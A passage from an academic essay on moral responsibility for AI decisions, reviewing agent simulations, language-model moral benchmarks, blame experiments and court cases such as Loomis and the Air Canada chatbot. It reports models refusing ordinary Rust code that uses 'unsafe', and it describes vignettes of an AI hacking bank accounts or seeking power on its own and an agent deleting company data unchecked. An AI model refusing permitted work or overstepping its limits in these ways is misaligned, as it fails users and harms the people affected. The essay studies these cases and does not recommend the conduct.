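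The hazard rule creates a conflict that is harder to resolve. The deontic agent differs from the amoral one only in obeying this rule, and it fails to rescue 189 of the 1,000 assigned victims, all of whom the amoral agent saves. The dutiful agent fails about as many, although it makes up for this by rescuing other people. The simulation cannot determine whether those extra rescues and perfect obedience to the rule are worth 189 failed assignments. That depends on how much weight each is given, which the programmers decided when they made the rule absolute.

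The conflict nearly disappeared when the researchers made each hazard cell take five extra units of time to cross. Breaking the rule then also slowed agents down, and the amoral agent rescued only 72.6% of its assigned victims, against 81.3% for the deontic agent and 81.2% for the dutiful one. The dutiful agent rescued the most people overall and never entered a hazard zone. An agent can therefore appear skilled at resolving conflicts in a setting where the values mostly favor the same actions.

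The experiment is relevant to control and to keeping commitments. A dutiful agent changes its route when a detour would endanger John, so it responds to at least that reason. But the programmers specified which facts matter, so the agent did not have to recognize the conflict, and the simulation does not represent what the agent owes John's family if it arrives too late. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave open whether the agents' computational intentions are genuine intentions.

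### Calculating responsibility for several values

A program can also calculate what an agent is responsible for. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had followed another strategy while everybody else acted as they did. Let Sat(H) be the list of values that the actual course of events H satisfies or violates, and Sat(H′) the same list for the alternative. The agent is responsible for

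X = Sat(H) \ Sat(H′),

which means everything on the first list that is not on the second. It is "passively responsible" for X if at least one alternative strategy gives this result.

Suppose a cleaning robot has time to water the plants or empty the bins, but not both. If it does neither, it is responsible for the dry plants and for the full bins, because it could have prevented either one. But it is not responsible for the combination, since no strategy would have prevented both. It would be responsible for the combination if it had time for both jobs.

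If the robot waters the plants, the comparison with emptying the bins makes it responsible for a different combination of healthy plants and full bins. A hospital that gives Ben the bed is responsible both for treating him and for breaking its promise to Ana. Because the definition includes the loss as well as the gain, it captures something like a moral remainder, but it does not determine whether the hospital owes an apology.

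In Parker and colleagues' account, if the robot goes to the bins and finds a customer blocking them, it has an excuse, because its plan would have worked better than the alternative if the customer had stood in front of the plants instead. An agent has no such excuse if the alternative would have done at least as well whatever other people did.

The robot can use these definitions before acting. For each strategy, it finds the greatest responsibility it might incur, then picks the strategy for which this is smallest. Parker and colleagues prove that this is the same as minimizing worst-case regret, the gap between what an agent gets and the best it could have got given what others did. If excuses count, a strategy is acceptable exactly when no other strategy does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. At least one strategy always passes both tests.

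The method needs a ranking to determine which case is worst, so it sorts values into levels of priority and counts how many the agent satisfies and violates at the top level before moving to the next. If promises and health are on the same level, breaking one promise to secure one health benefit scores zero, the same as if nothing had been gained or lost. The method therefore cannot represent a hard choice. It treats the choice between Ana and Ben either as a tie or as clearly settled in favor of whichever value its designers ranked higher.

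A program can also calculate who is responsible without being responsible itself, just as an accountant can work out who owes a debt without owing it. The hospital's program would do the same calculation whether it applied the definition to the doctor, the manager or itself. The definition requires only that the agent had another strategy and that somebody listed the values. A thermostat with two settings would count as responsible for a cold room if its other setting would have warmed the room. The method identifies a precise form of causal responsibility, which can help people decide whom to question but cannot show that anyone deserves blame.

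### Whether language models notice a conflict and weigh it

In ordinary use, nobody gives a language model a list of the facts that matter, so it might have to recognize a conflict for itself. Most tests do not check whether it can. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models from 2020 to 2025 in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026). In nearly all of them, researchers picked out the morally relevant facts before giving the model the case. By their count, only one study gave models a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more.

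A model may discuss a conflict intelligently when a paragraph explains that the hospital promised Ana the bed but Ben would benefit more. On a ward, it would have to find the conflict itself. The promise might appear in one line of a nurse's note among hundreds of pages of records, and a model that missed it would treat the case as easy.

Newer tests use more detailed cases but still describe the conflict to the model. For *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese with help from language models and human annotators. In one, the government is about to ban a pesticide dealer's products, which have polluted the rivers. He wants to switch to safer methods, but his father calls this a betrayal of the family, farmers resist and rival dealers threaten a boycott. The model being tested writes what it would do and why. Two other models match its answer to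 one or more of four prepared options. Annotators have listed points for each option, and the two models count how many of these the answer covers. An answer that covered 9 of an option's 13 points would score about 69 out of 100 for that option.

GPT-5.1 scored highest of the eight models in every category of values. The score is evidence that a model can produce relevant considerations about consequences, risk, responsibility and feasibility. But because the dealer has already described his predicament, the score is weak evidence that the model would have noticed a predicament on its own.

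*MoReBench* (2025) comes closer to testing how models weigh considerations. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Some criteria concern whether the model identified a particular consideration, and others whether it explained how considerations bear on one another. For 500 of the dilemmas, the researchers graded the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering, or the summaries that some companies provide instead.

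On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice and 52.7% of those about identifying considerations, but only 47.9% of those about combining considerations and justifying trade-offs. On this last measure, scores ranged from 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1% for one of the Qwen3 models. These models date from 2025, and later ones may score higher. The results show that a model can be good at avoiding harmful advice without being good at justifying a trade-off, such as breaking a promise for the sake of another value.

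The test suits hard choices because a model can score well whichever side it takes. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets received almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55. Length is a problem, however, because longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families, a smaller model outscored the largest, apparently because it wrote out more of its steps.

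A model's written justification may be well reasoned and still omit the reasons that produced its choice. A doctor who stands by her decision gives the reasons she acted on rather than an argument she found afterwards. Snoswell and colleagues found no study that checked whether a model's justification was the actual basis for its verdict. Researchers could test this by changing the consideration a model cites and seeing whether its choice changes. If a model's stated reason for choosing one patient, Ben, over another, Ana, is that Ben is sicker, but it still chooses him when Ana is sicker, the stated reason is wrong.

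### When the instructions themselves conflict

Developers try to settle some conflicts in advance with a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that such documents leave open. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had models write requests in which the two values conflicted. Twelve models from four companies then answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model rated each answer's stance on each value from 0 (extreme opposition) to 6 (extreme support).

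In more than 220,000 cases, at least two models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most of the models disagreed widely. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini prioritized emotional depth and OpenAI's and xAI's models prioritized efficiency. A hospital that switched model suppliers could therefore change how it treats promises without anyone deciding to.

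The researchers also compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. Three judging models, deciding by majority vote, found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of cases where the five largely agreed and 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. If very different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may be at fault. Under OpenAI's specification, for example, models should assume that users have good intentions, but also avoid helping with harm. A researcher may have a legitimate need for information that someone else could use dangerously. A model would break one instruction by giving it to her and the other by refusing, as with van Fraassen's clashing imperatives.

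The judges sometimes disagreed about what the specification requires. Each pair reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of the answers, so the exact rates of rule-breaking are uncertain. The examples are better evidence than the rates because anyone can read the two instructions and see that they conflict.

However, models can disagree because some of them make mistakes, so disagreement does not show that a choice is hard. The twelve models resemble the ensemble that Wang proposed as a way for optimizers to detect hard choices, but nobody selected them for having acceptable weights. Several refused a request for code that used "unsafe" types in Rust, treating it as a conflict between helpfulness and safety, although "unsafe" is the name of an ordinary feature of that programming language.

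### Whether choices and stated values are stable

The wording of a question is not normally a reason to give one patient a bed instead of another. If a program chooses whichever patient the question lists first, its choice depends on something other than the patients' claims. Rewording tests therefore provide evidence about whether a program has control, which requires an agent to respond to reasons in an intelligible pattern.

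Asking the same question twice is a weaker test. In DailyDilemmas, Chiu, Jiang and Choi's collection of 1,360 everyday cases, a model must choose between two actions. In one example, reproduced in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), Emma must decide whether to make her state of health public, which sets honesty and courage against privacy and independence. According to *GYROval* (2026), when the researchers gave GPT-4-turbo 100 of the dilemmas five times, the results had a standard deviation of about one choice in 100. This shows that the model gives repeatable results with fixed wording, but not what would happen if somebody described the dilemmas differently.

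In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of general questions about values. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between pairs drawn from 16 values, using five phrasings such as "Which is more important to uphold". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between the phrasings and 0 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.629 and Claude 0.550, so the order of their stated values depended partly on the wording.

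The researchers then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas about risky behaviour by AI systems. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and the researchers ranked the values by their wins, much as chess players are rated. These rankings agreed better across settings such as healthcare and education, with agreement of 0.692 for GPT-4o and 0.762 for Claude.

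That comparison is not quite fair, because it sets agreement between phrasings against agreement between settings. A stable ranking can also hide unstable choices. If a model picked privacy over care in a different 60% of cases each time, privacy would still rank higher every time. So neither figure shows whether a model that chose Ben would choose him again if somebody retold the story, which is what Ana's family would want to know. Snoswell and colleagues report that 28 of their 69 studies tested consistency across similar cases or repeated questions, and they describe the results as discouraging.

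The models' stated values predicted their choices poorly. On a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, the correlation between stated values and choices was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked, but first in their choices. With only 16 values, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance, so they do not show that the models choose against their stated values. But they are enough to show that a hospital should not buy a program on the basis of its stated values, such as keeping promises.

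People also misjudge their own values, and a doctor who does so can still be responsible for what she decides. But others can usually hold her to what she has said. If she tells Ana's family that she puts promises first, they can ask why she broke this one, and she may change her mind or her conduct. They have less basis for holding a model to its statement if phrasing the question differently would have produced a different statement.

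### Whether models admit that a choice is open

None of these tests directly measures whether a model will answer that the reasons do not settle a choice, and many do not allow that answer. DailyDilemmas requires a model to choose one of two actions. Mixtral-8x7B answered only about 75% of the dilemmas, and the missing answers could have come from caution, a formatting failure or a judgment that neither action was better. The ranking method of Chiu and colleagues ranks a model's values even if the model picks at random whenever a choice is hard.

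*MoReBench* gives models more room to admit that neither option has the stronger claim, but does not clearly reward them for it. It reports that Claude models often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps, and that they scored low on helpfulness. This may be a real fault, since the hospital has one bed and cannot compromise between two patients. A good answer could say that neither patient has the stronger claim and then explain how to choose. But a grader who counts practical recommendations may not distinguish an honest report of a hard choice from a vague answer.

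A better test could use the small-improvement argument. Researchers could ask a model whether Ana or Ben should get a hospital bed, and allow it to answer that neither option is better. They could then change the case so that Ben, if given the bed, would go home a day earlier than in the first version. Only a model that had treated the original choice as an exact tie would now have to choose Ben. A third version, in which Ben would die without the bed, would identify models that call every choice hard. Researchers would have to repeat all three versions in many phrasings, because they couldn't isolate the effect of the one-day difference if a model's answers changed with the wording.

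Chang's proposal that machines should pass hard choices to people depends on the machines' ability to recognize which choices are hard. A model that labeled too many choices as hard would send a doctor so many cases that she stopped reading them.

### What a good score is evidence for

If a future model identified the promise in the nurse's note, weighed it sensibly, chose the same patient under every phrasing when the case was clear, and flagged the case when it was unclear, it would pass every test. This would be strong evidence of competence and would support a claim about control, since the model would be responding to reasons. But it would not settle whether the model meets Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, which concerns the history of the process behind the decision, because test answers don't reveal that history.

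The scores would not show that the model felt anything, because two systems that gave the same answers would get the same scores even if only one was conscious. Asking the model whether it regrets Ana's loss would not help much, since it learned from text in which people express regret and could say the same things whether or not it felt any. Véliz could therefore accept every result and still deny that the model acts for moral reasons.

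The scores also would not show that the model deserved blame. Even for people, competence does not settle how much blame they deserve, since a skilled doctor may deserve none and a careless one a great deal. When Snoswell and colleagues write about what a language model ought to do, they mean that its failures could justify blaming the user or the developer. They do not claim that the model itself is culpable.

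## Experiments on whom people blame

People may blame a program whether or not it deserves blame. Psychologists study this with short invented stories called vignettes. In one version of a story a person makes a decision, and in the other a machine makes the same decision. The rest of the story is the same, so if participants respond differently to the two versions, it is probably because of who decided.

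### Dilemmas about whom to save

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues applied this method to the trolley problem, a dilemma in which somebody can save several people by sacrificing one. Scheutz and Malle explain that the design shows where people's expectations of robots and humans match or differ when two norms conflict. The 316 participants in the two online experiments expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of the others, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally thought that a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but blamed her more for making it than for doing nothing.

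Participants in the trolley problem may have blamed the robot because they want robots to save as many lives as possible, or because it failed to act. *Innocence over utilitarianism* removed the option of doing nothing. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, a robot or a human had to rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent victim than when it rescued the two culpable people. The paper also reports the same pattern in a web survey of about 19,000 people. So participants cared who had caused the accident as well as how many people the robot saved.

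Another experiment found no clear difference in how much people blamed humans and machines. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked 973 people in the United States about cars that could hit either one pedestrian or five. In one story, the car stays on course and kills the five instead of swerving and killing the one. On a 100-point scale that combines blame with causal responsibility, a human driving alone scored 38.1 and a fully autonomous car 35.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Based on Malle's result, we would have expected the machine to score higher. But the comparison is rough because the autonomous car's score averages ratings of the car, its manufacturer and its programmer.

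The same experiment suggests that people blame a bad choice less when values conflict. In two similar experiments without a dilemma, one driver correctly stayed on course, and another took over and swerved into a pedestrian. The blame score for the driver who swerved was 56 to 63 points higher. When the choice was between killing one person and killing five, the score for the driver who chose to kill five was only about 12 points higher. One reason may be that participants disagreed about which choice was right. Awad and colleagues note that a German ethics commission opposed programming cars to trade some victims' lives against others', and they warn that findings about plain mistakes may not apply to dilemmas.

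In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report that many people would rather machines did not make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. They attribute this partly to a belief that machines lack a complete mind. This is compatible with Malle's result, since people can object to a robot deciding and still expect it to save the larger group if it does decide.

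People therefore sometimes expect a machine to resolve a dilemma differently from a person, but how differently depends on the dilemma. If Malle's result carried over to the hospital, people would blame a program more than a doctor for keeping the promise to Ana when Ben would have benefited more. But all these stories involve a choice between some people's lives and others', so they are weak evidence about how people would react to a conflict between a promise and a benefit.

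### What people mean when they blame a machine

Most of these experiments measure blame in general, but in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked about eight senses of responsibility separately. Their stories were about bail, where a court has to balance the defendant's rights against the risk of another crime. The defendants in them were real people from Broward County, Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had scored for risk.

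In one study, 200 people judged an adviser to the court, and in another, 194 people judged whoever made the decision. Each participant read about four humans and four AI programs and rated statements about them from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| Sense of responsibility | What participants thought |
|---|---|
| Having the task, the authority, the skills or a duty to oversee the outcome | Humans had more of each, by at least 0.2 points |
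| Having to justify the decision | The highest rating for humans and AI alike; human advisers scored 0.17 points more than AI advisers, but decision-makers did not differ significantly |
| Causing the outcome | Humans and AI did not differ significantly |
| Deserving praise | Human decision-makers deserved clearly more than AI ones, but advisers did not differ significantly |
| Deserving blame or owing compensation | The lowest ratings, with no significant difference between humans and AI |

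Participants were reluctant to blame anybody for a bail decision, so we cannot infer from the result on blame whether they would blame a machine as much as a person for a serious failing.

Participants most wanted both humans and machines to justify their decisions. This finding shows that people want reasons, but not that they think a program can answer for its decisions. The statement they rated was that the program "should justify" its decision. Someone could agree because she wants a list of the factors that raised the defendant's score, which the court or the manufacturer could supply.

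Blame is ambiguous too. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who blame a car might mean that the car itself should be punished, or that the company behind it should be. Or they might blame the car as we blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes, without implying that anyone deserves punishment. Their participants rated blame and causal responsibility so similarly that the researchers combined the two ratings, which makes this last reading hard to rule out.

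*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, specifically about fault, in which 199 people in the United States acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on whether a party was careless, whether the harm would have happened without it, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Each then judged two of four cases, such as one in which an AI agent deletes a company's data.

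Participants had to say whether the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI each had any fault at all. A scale from 0 to 100, by contrast, encourages people to give every party some fault. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One participant gave the agent that deleted data 65% of the fault because it had not checked with anyone first. But the AI received no fault in about three-quarters of the individual judgments.

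A belief that AI systems have feelings does not seem to explain the blame. Participants also rated how much the AI systems they use can plan and control themselves, and how much these systems can feel pleasure and pain. The fault they assigned had a correlation of 0.12 with the ratings for planning and 0.11 with those for feeling, and either could be due to chance. Two-thirds of participants thought that these systems feel nothing. Véliz argues that only a being that can feel can be morally responsible, but participants did not seem to apply that condition when they assigned fault.

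### Whether blaming a machine excuses the people around it

If people have a fixed amount of blame to assign, any blame they give a machine reduces the blame they give others. Awad and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2017 with 786 participants. In their scenario, a car has one driver who steers and a second who is supposed to correct the first driver's mistakes. Neither driver swerves to avoid a pedestrian, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated each driver separately, so they could blame both heavily.

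| First driver | Second driver | Score for first | Score for second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

Human drivers scored between 72 and 78 for blame whether they shared the car with a person or a machine, but machines scored 10 to 15 points lower when they shared it with a human than with another machine. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent drivers, so a belief that machines drive worse does not explain the difference. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed a machine about as much as a human.

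A doctor who approves a program's mistaken recommendation is in a similar position to the human driver, so if the pattern holds in hospitals, people will blame her more than the program, even though both made the mistake. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards car manufacturers for the same reason. People in fully autonomous cars scored about 30 even though they had no control, which fits Elish's warning about moral crumple zones.

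Language-model agents differ from these cars because they can choose how to pursue a goal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In the first of five studies, a user asks the system only to make money, and it decides to hack the accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

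Two further studies, with about 160 participants each, varied who made the decision and then swapped the roles of human and AI.

| Story | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks AI for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI seeks power for itself and decides to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
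| AI asks human for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When only one agent chose the crime, participants mostly blamed that agent. But they also judged humans more harshly than AIs in the same role. A human who decided to hack scored 94, compared with 74 for an AI, and a human who obeyed an order to hack scored 87, compared with 47 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought a human was freer to refuse.

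In the table, the user's blame score is 87 when he orders a crime and 50 when he only asks for money and the AI chooses the crime. The second user may have received less blame because he did less wrong, rather than because the machine took over some of his blame. To isolate the machine's effect, researchers would have to keep the second user's request the same and replace the AI with a human assistant who also decides to hack.

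Carro and Lagnado also tested two other versions of the story in which the user's request stayed the same. In one, they added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Participants blamed the user less, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the other, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame rating fell from 50 to 28, while participants rated the model's blame at 70 and the tool's at 79.

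This result suggests that machines can reduce the blame people receive, depending on how someone describes the machines. It needs a direct replication, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and the second was about eight years older on average. If the result replicates, a company could change how harshly people judge its customers just by describing one product as several agents.

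Nguyen and colleagues did the opposite and removed the machine as a party participants could blame. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the four parties. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Three participants gave the same first answer in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then diverged:

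- One gave the AI's whole share to the company, which rose to 55%.
- One kept the other parties in roughly the same proportions, at 12%, 47% and 41%.
- One raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and lowered the company to 30%.

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with noticeably more fault. This count overstates the shift, because the shares must add up to 100%, so even someone who kept the other parties' proportions the same would have to raise all their shares. In 26 of 95 judgments, the victim, the user or both received more fault than this proportional increase would give them.

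Most participants did not pass the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, which suggests that they did not blame the AI only as a stand-in for the company. A hospital's supplier therefore might not inherit all the blame that people direct at its program. Some of it may fall on the doctor who used the program, or even on Ana for relying on a promise.

### Whether common judgment is evidence of desert

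All these experiments measure how people assign blame, and people can blame someone who does not deserve it. If nine out of ten participants blamed a driver for a crash caused by a hidden brake fault, we would conclude that they were mistaken or did not know about the fault.

The findings matter more on Tigard's view that being responsible depends on social practices of holding one another responsible. Lima and colleagues add that these practices serve purposes such as deterring harm and reaffirming shared values, and depend on how people perceive the agents involved. They suggest that holding AI systems responsible alongside humans might fit public opinion.

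People also seem to assign blame according to conditions much like the ones philosophers propose, rather than merely venting. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether the victim, the user and the company had each caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. They compared pairs of parties that had caused harm unintentionally. In 84% of the pairs where one party met more of these conditions, participants gave that party at least as much fault as the other. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have produced this result only 58% of the time. The test covered only people and companies, not the AI.

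Critics reply that something can be a common target of blame without being a suitable one. Lima and colleagues report that some critics think it meaningless to hold a machine responsible, because it does not understand the consequences of its actions or people's reactions to them. Defenders of the practice view cannot dismiss this objection, because the practice itself excuses people who lack such understanding. If machines also lack it, people who blame them are breaking their own rules, no matter how many people do so.

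There is also evidence that blame can produce the beliefs that are supposed to justify it. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes a chatbot or a human assistant that acts either immorally or neutrally. After an immoral act, participants attributed more capacity for wrongdoing to both kinds of assistant, and the increase was larger for the chatbot. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people who could not find an intentional agent to blame began to see intentions in others. If the need for someone to blame leads people to believe that a program meant harm, their belief is poor evidence that it did.

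The effect of dividing the AI into two components raises a similar doubt. The user made the same request in both stories, so he cannot have deserved 50 points of blame in one and 28 in the other unless the extra detail gave participants relevant information about him. Judgments that change with the description are unreliable evidence of what someone deserves, just as a language model's choices are unreliable evidence of its values if they change with the phrasing.

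A defender of the practice view can answer that the view depends on people's considered judgment, after they have learned how the system works and heard the objections, rather than on their first reaction to a short story. Researchers could measure that judgment by explaining to participants what a program can and cannot understand, then asking them again whether it deserves blame. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to doing this, but they told participants only that the law does not let an AI bear fault, which does not settle whether it deserves blame.

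Defenders of the practice view also have to specify whose practice counts. Awad and colleagues, Lima and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues recruited their participants online in the United States, and Carro and Lagnado also included people from Britain. Lima's participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans overall. People disagreed even within these groups, as most, but not all, of Nguyen's mock jurors assigned the AI no fault.

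Scheutz and Malle use such findings more modestly, proposing that people's expectations should inform the functional, moral and legal requirements for robots that can take or save lives, so that people find the robots' actions as acceptable as possible. A hospital could follow this advice by asking patients how its program should weigh promises against medical benefit, without deciding whether the program could ever deserve blame.

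## Who answered in court cases and public inquiries

A court or parliamentary committee, unlike people who blame a program in an experiment, has to establish who will pay, explain or change something, so its records show where responsibility ends up in practice. These records are weak evidence of what anyone deserves, because few cases are well documented and the ones that reach a court are not typical. The law also has other aims, chiefly to compensate people for losses and to deter others from causing them. A program has no money and a fine would not deter it, so a court would have reason to hold a company liable even if the program could be morally responsible.

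### A risk score at a sentencing hearing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge ordered a report on him that included scores from COMPAS. The company Northpointe designed this program to help prison and probation staff plan treatment and supervision. COMPAS compares a person's history with data on similar people and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

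Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe keeps its formula secret, so he could not find out how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him. He argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge, could check its 21 questions and answers, and could argue that the scores were wrong. But correct answers will still produce a wrong score if the secret weights are wrong.

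The justices restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently of the scores. Every report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack summarized the rule as allowing judges to consider COMPAS but not to rely on it.

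The judge therefore still made the decision. He later said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. This is hard to verify because nobody can rerun a judge's decision with one input removed, as an engineer can with a program. He also made the statement after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and at the original hearing he had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community.

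Even a perfect forecast of whether Loomis would reoffend would not have determined his sentence. Judges use sentences to deter crime, rehabilitate offenders, keep dangerous people away from others and give offenders the punishment they deserve. The risk of reoffending matters to some of these purposes, but not to how much punishment Loomis deserved for what he had already done. Someone would still have had to decide how much public safety counts if it called for a longer sentence than he deserved.

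Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers, yet had refused a written submission from Northpointe. Meaningful human control requires at least one person who understands what a system can do. A judge who lacks this understanding cannot answer for the score, though he can answer for his other reasons.

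### Accuracy against transparency

Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, imagines a clearer conflict. A program helps judges predict reoffending more accurately, but the company will supply it only if the formula stays secret, and no open program is as accurate. A court must then choose between accuracy and transparency. In Loomis's case, it was uncertain whether accepting a secret formula gave the court more accurate predictions. A New York study had found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, although a later study for the same system described it as reliable.

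Petersen points out that some conflicts disappear once we specify what the values require. If transparency does not require showing the formula to everyone, the company could perhaps show it to the court and the defence in confidence. He compares three ways of treating the conflicts that remain.

One way to resolve such a conflict is to rank the values. If transparency always came before accuracy, courts would reject the secret program however well it predicted. But Petersen found no detailed ranking of this kind for AI. A European Commission document from 2020 seems to put human flourishing, progress and innovation above everything else, but it leaves accuracy and transparency on the same level.

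Another approach reduces all values to one, as Mill did with happiness. Accuracy and transparency would then matter only as means to well-being. Petersen replies that people would still disagree about which of the two does more to promote well-being, so they would have much the same argument.

Petersen prefers to accept that some conflicts cannot be resolved, meaning that neither program is morally better. In those cases, he thinks society should decide through democratic debate that includes the people affected. He admits that it is hard to know which conflicts these are. His case for public debate does not depend on knowing, because officials who are unsure of the right answer also have reason to consult the people who will live with the result.

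The Wisconsin justices took a different approach to the secret formula. They let judges see the scores but limited how much weight judges could give them. This protects defendants from hidden errors in the scores, but a score can make a sentence more accurate only if it can change the sentence. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. Here the justices put accuracy first, replying that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women.

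### Using a system to hide a decision

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe how people can use a system to hide their own responsibility. They imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a field of study. She has the authority to do it but fears her colleagues' anger, so she appoints a committee of people who she knows want the same thing. When colleagues complain, she tells them that it was the committee's decision. In the paper's definition, an agent launders its agency when all of the following are true:

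1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It gives another person, process or system a causal role in them.
3. It presents that person, process or system as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. This obscures how far the agent itself caused the result.
5. As a result, the agent fails to account properly for something it is responsible for.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Suppose a second department head expects the same result but appoints a committee because she believes in democratic decisions. She only has to explain why she appointed it, and she can. Laundering does not require a bad decision. Abolishing the field may have been right, but whether or not the first department head deserves blame for the result, she evaded answerability by preventing her colleagues from asking for her real reasons.

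The paper's example from education is Houston's school district, which set out in 2012 to dismiss its least effective teachers. The district used EVAAS, a secret formula that estimates how much each teacher contributes to students' results on annual tests. In the first three years, it removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers whom EVAAS rated ineffective. It also announced that it would not correct individual scores, because changing one would mean paying to repeat the analysis for the whole district and might change every other teacher's score. When accuracy for one teacher conflicted with saving money and keeping the other scores stable, the district decided against the teacher. Rubel and colleagues report that the teachers sued and a federal court sided with them on due process.

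They conclude that the district laundered its agency. It defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of students' progress, but progress also depends on many things teachers do not control. The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that such rankings of teachers are unstable even under the best conditions. A teacher who lost her job for being "ineffective" may therefore have received a false explanation.

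One could object that the district never denied dismissing anyone, and that openly giving a bad reason is different from hiding who decided. The charge is more convincing when applied to somebody's earlier decision at the district to treat students' progress as a measure of a teacher's merit. A teacher who sees only her score may not realize that somebody made a choice she could question.

Rubel and colleagues do not think the court laundered its agency in Loomis's case, because the trial judge gave reasons of his own and the state's highest court required other judges to do the same. A judge who wrote only that he agreed with COMPAS would be laundering his agency. They also consider that the judge may have unknowingly adopted the program's conclusion and then found reasons for it. His explanation would then hide the program's influence instead of his own, and requiring judges to state independent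 reasons would not reveal this.

A hospital manager who told Ana's family only that "the computer chose Ben" would be using the computer to hide the hospital's own decision about how much promises should count. People can also use the claim that there is a responsibility gap to hide their decisions, for instance if a company sells a learning toy without testing it fully and then says that nobody could have foreseen that it would injure a child.

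### A chatbot's mistake

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for a chatbot's statements in a dispute over a refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

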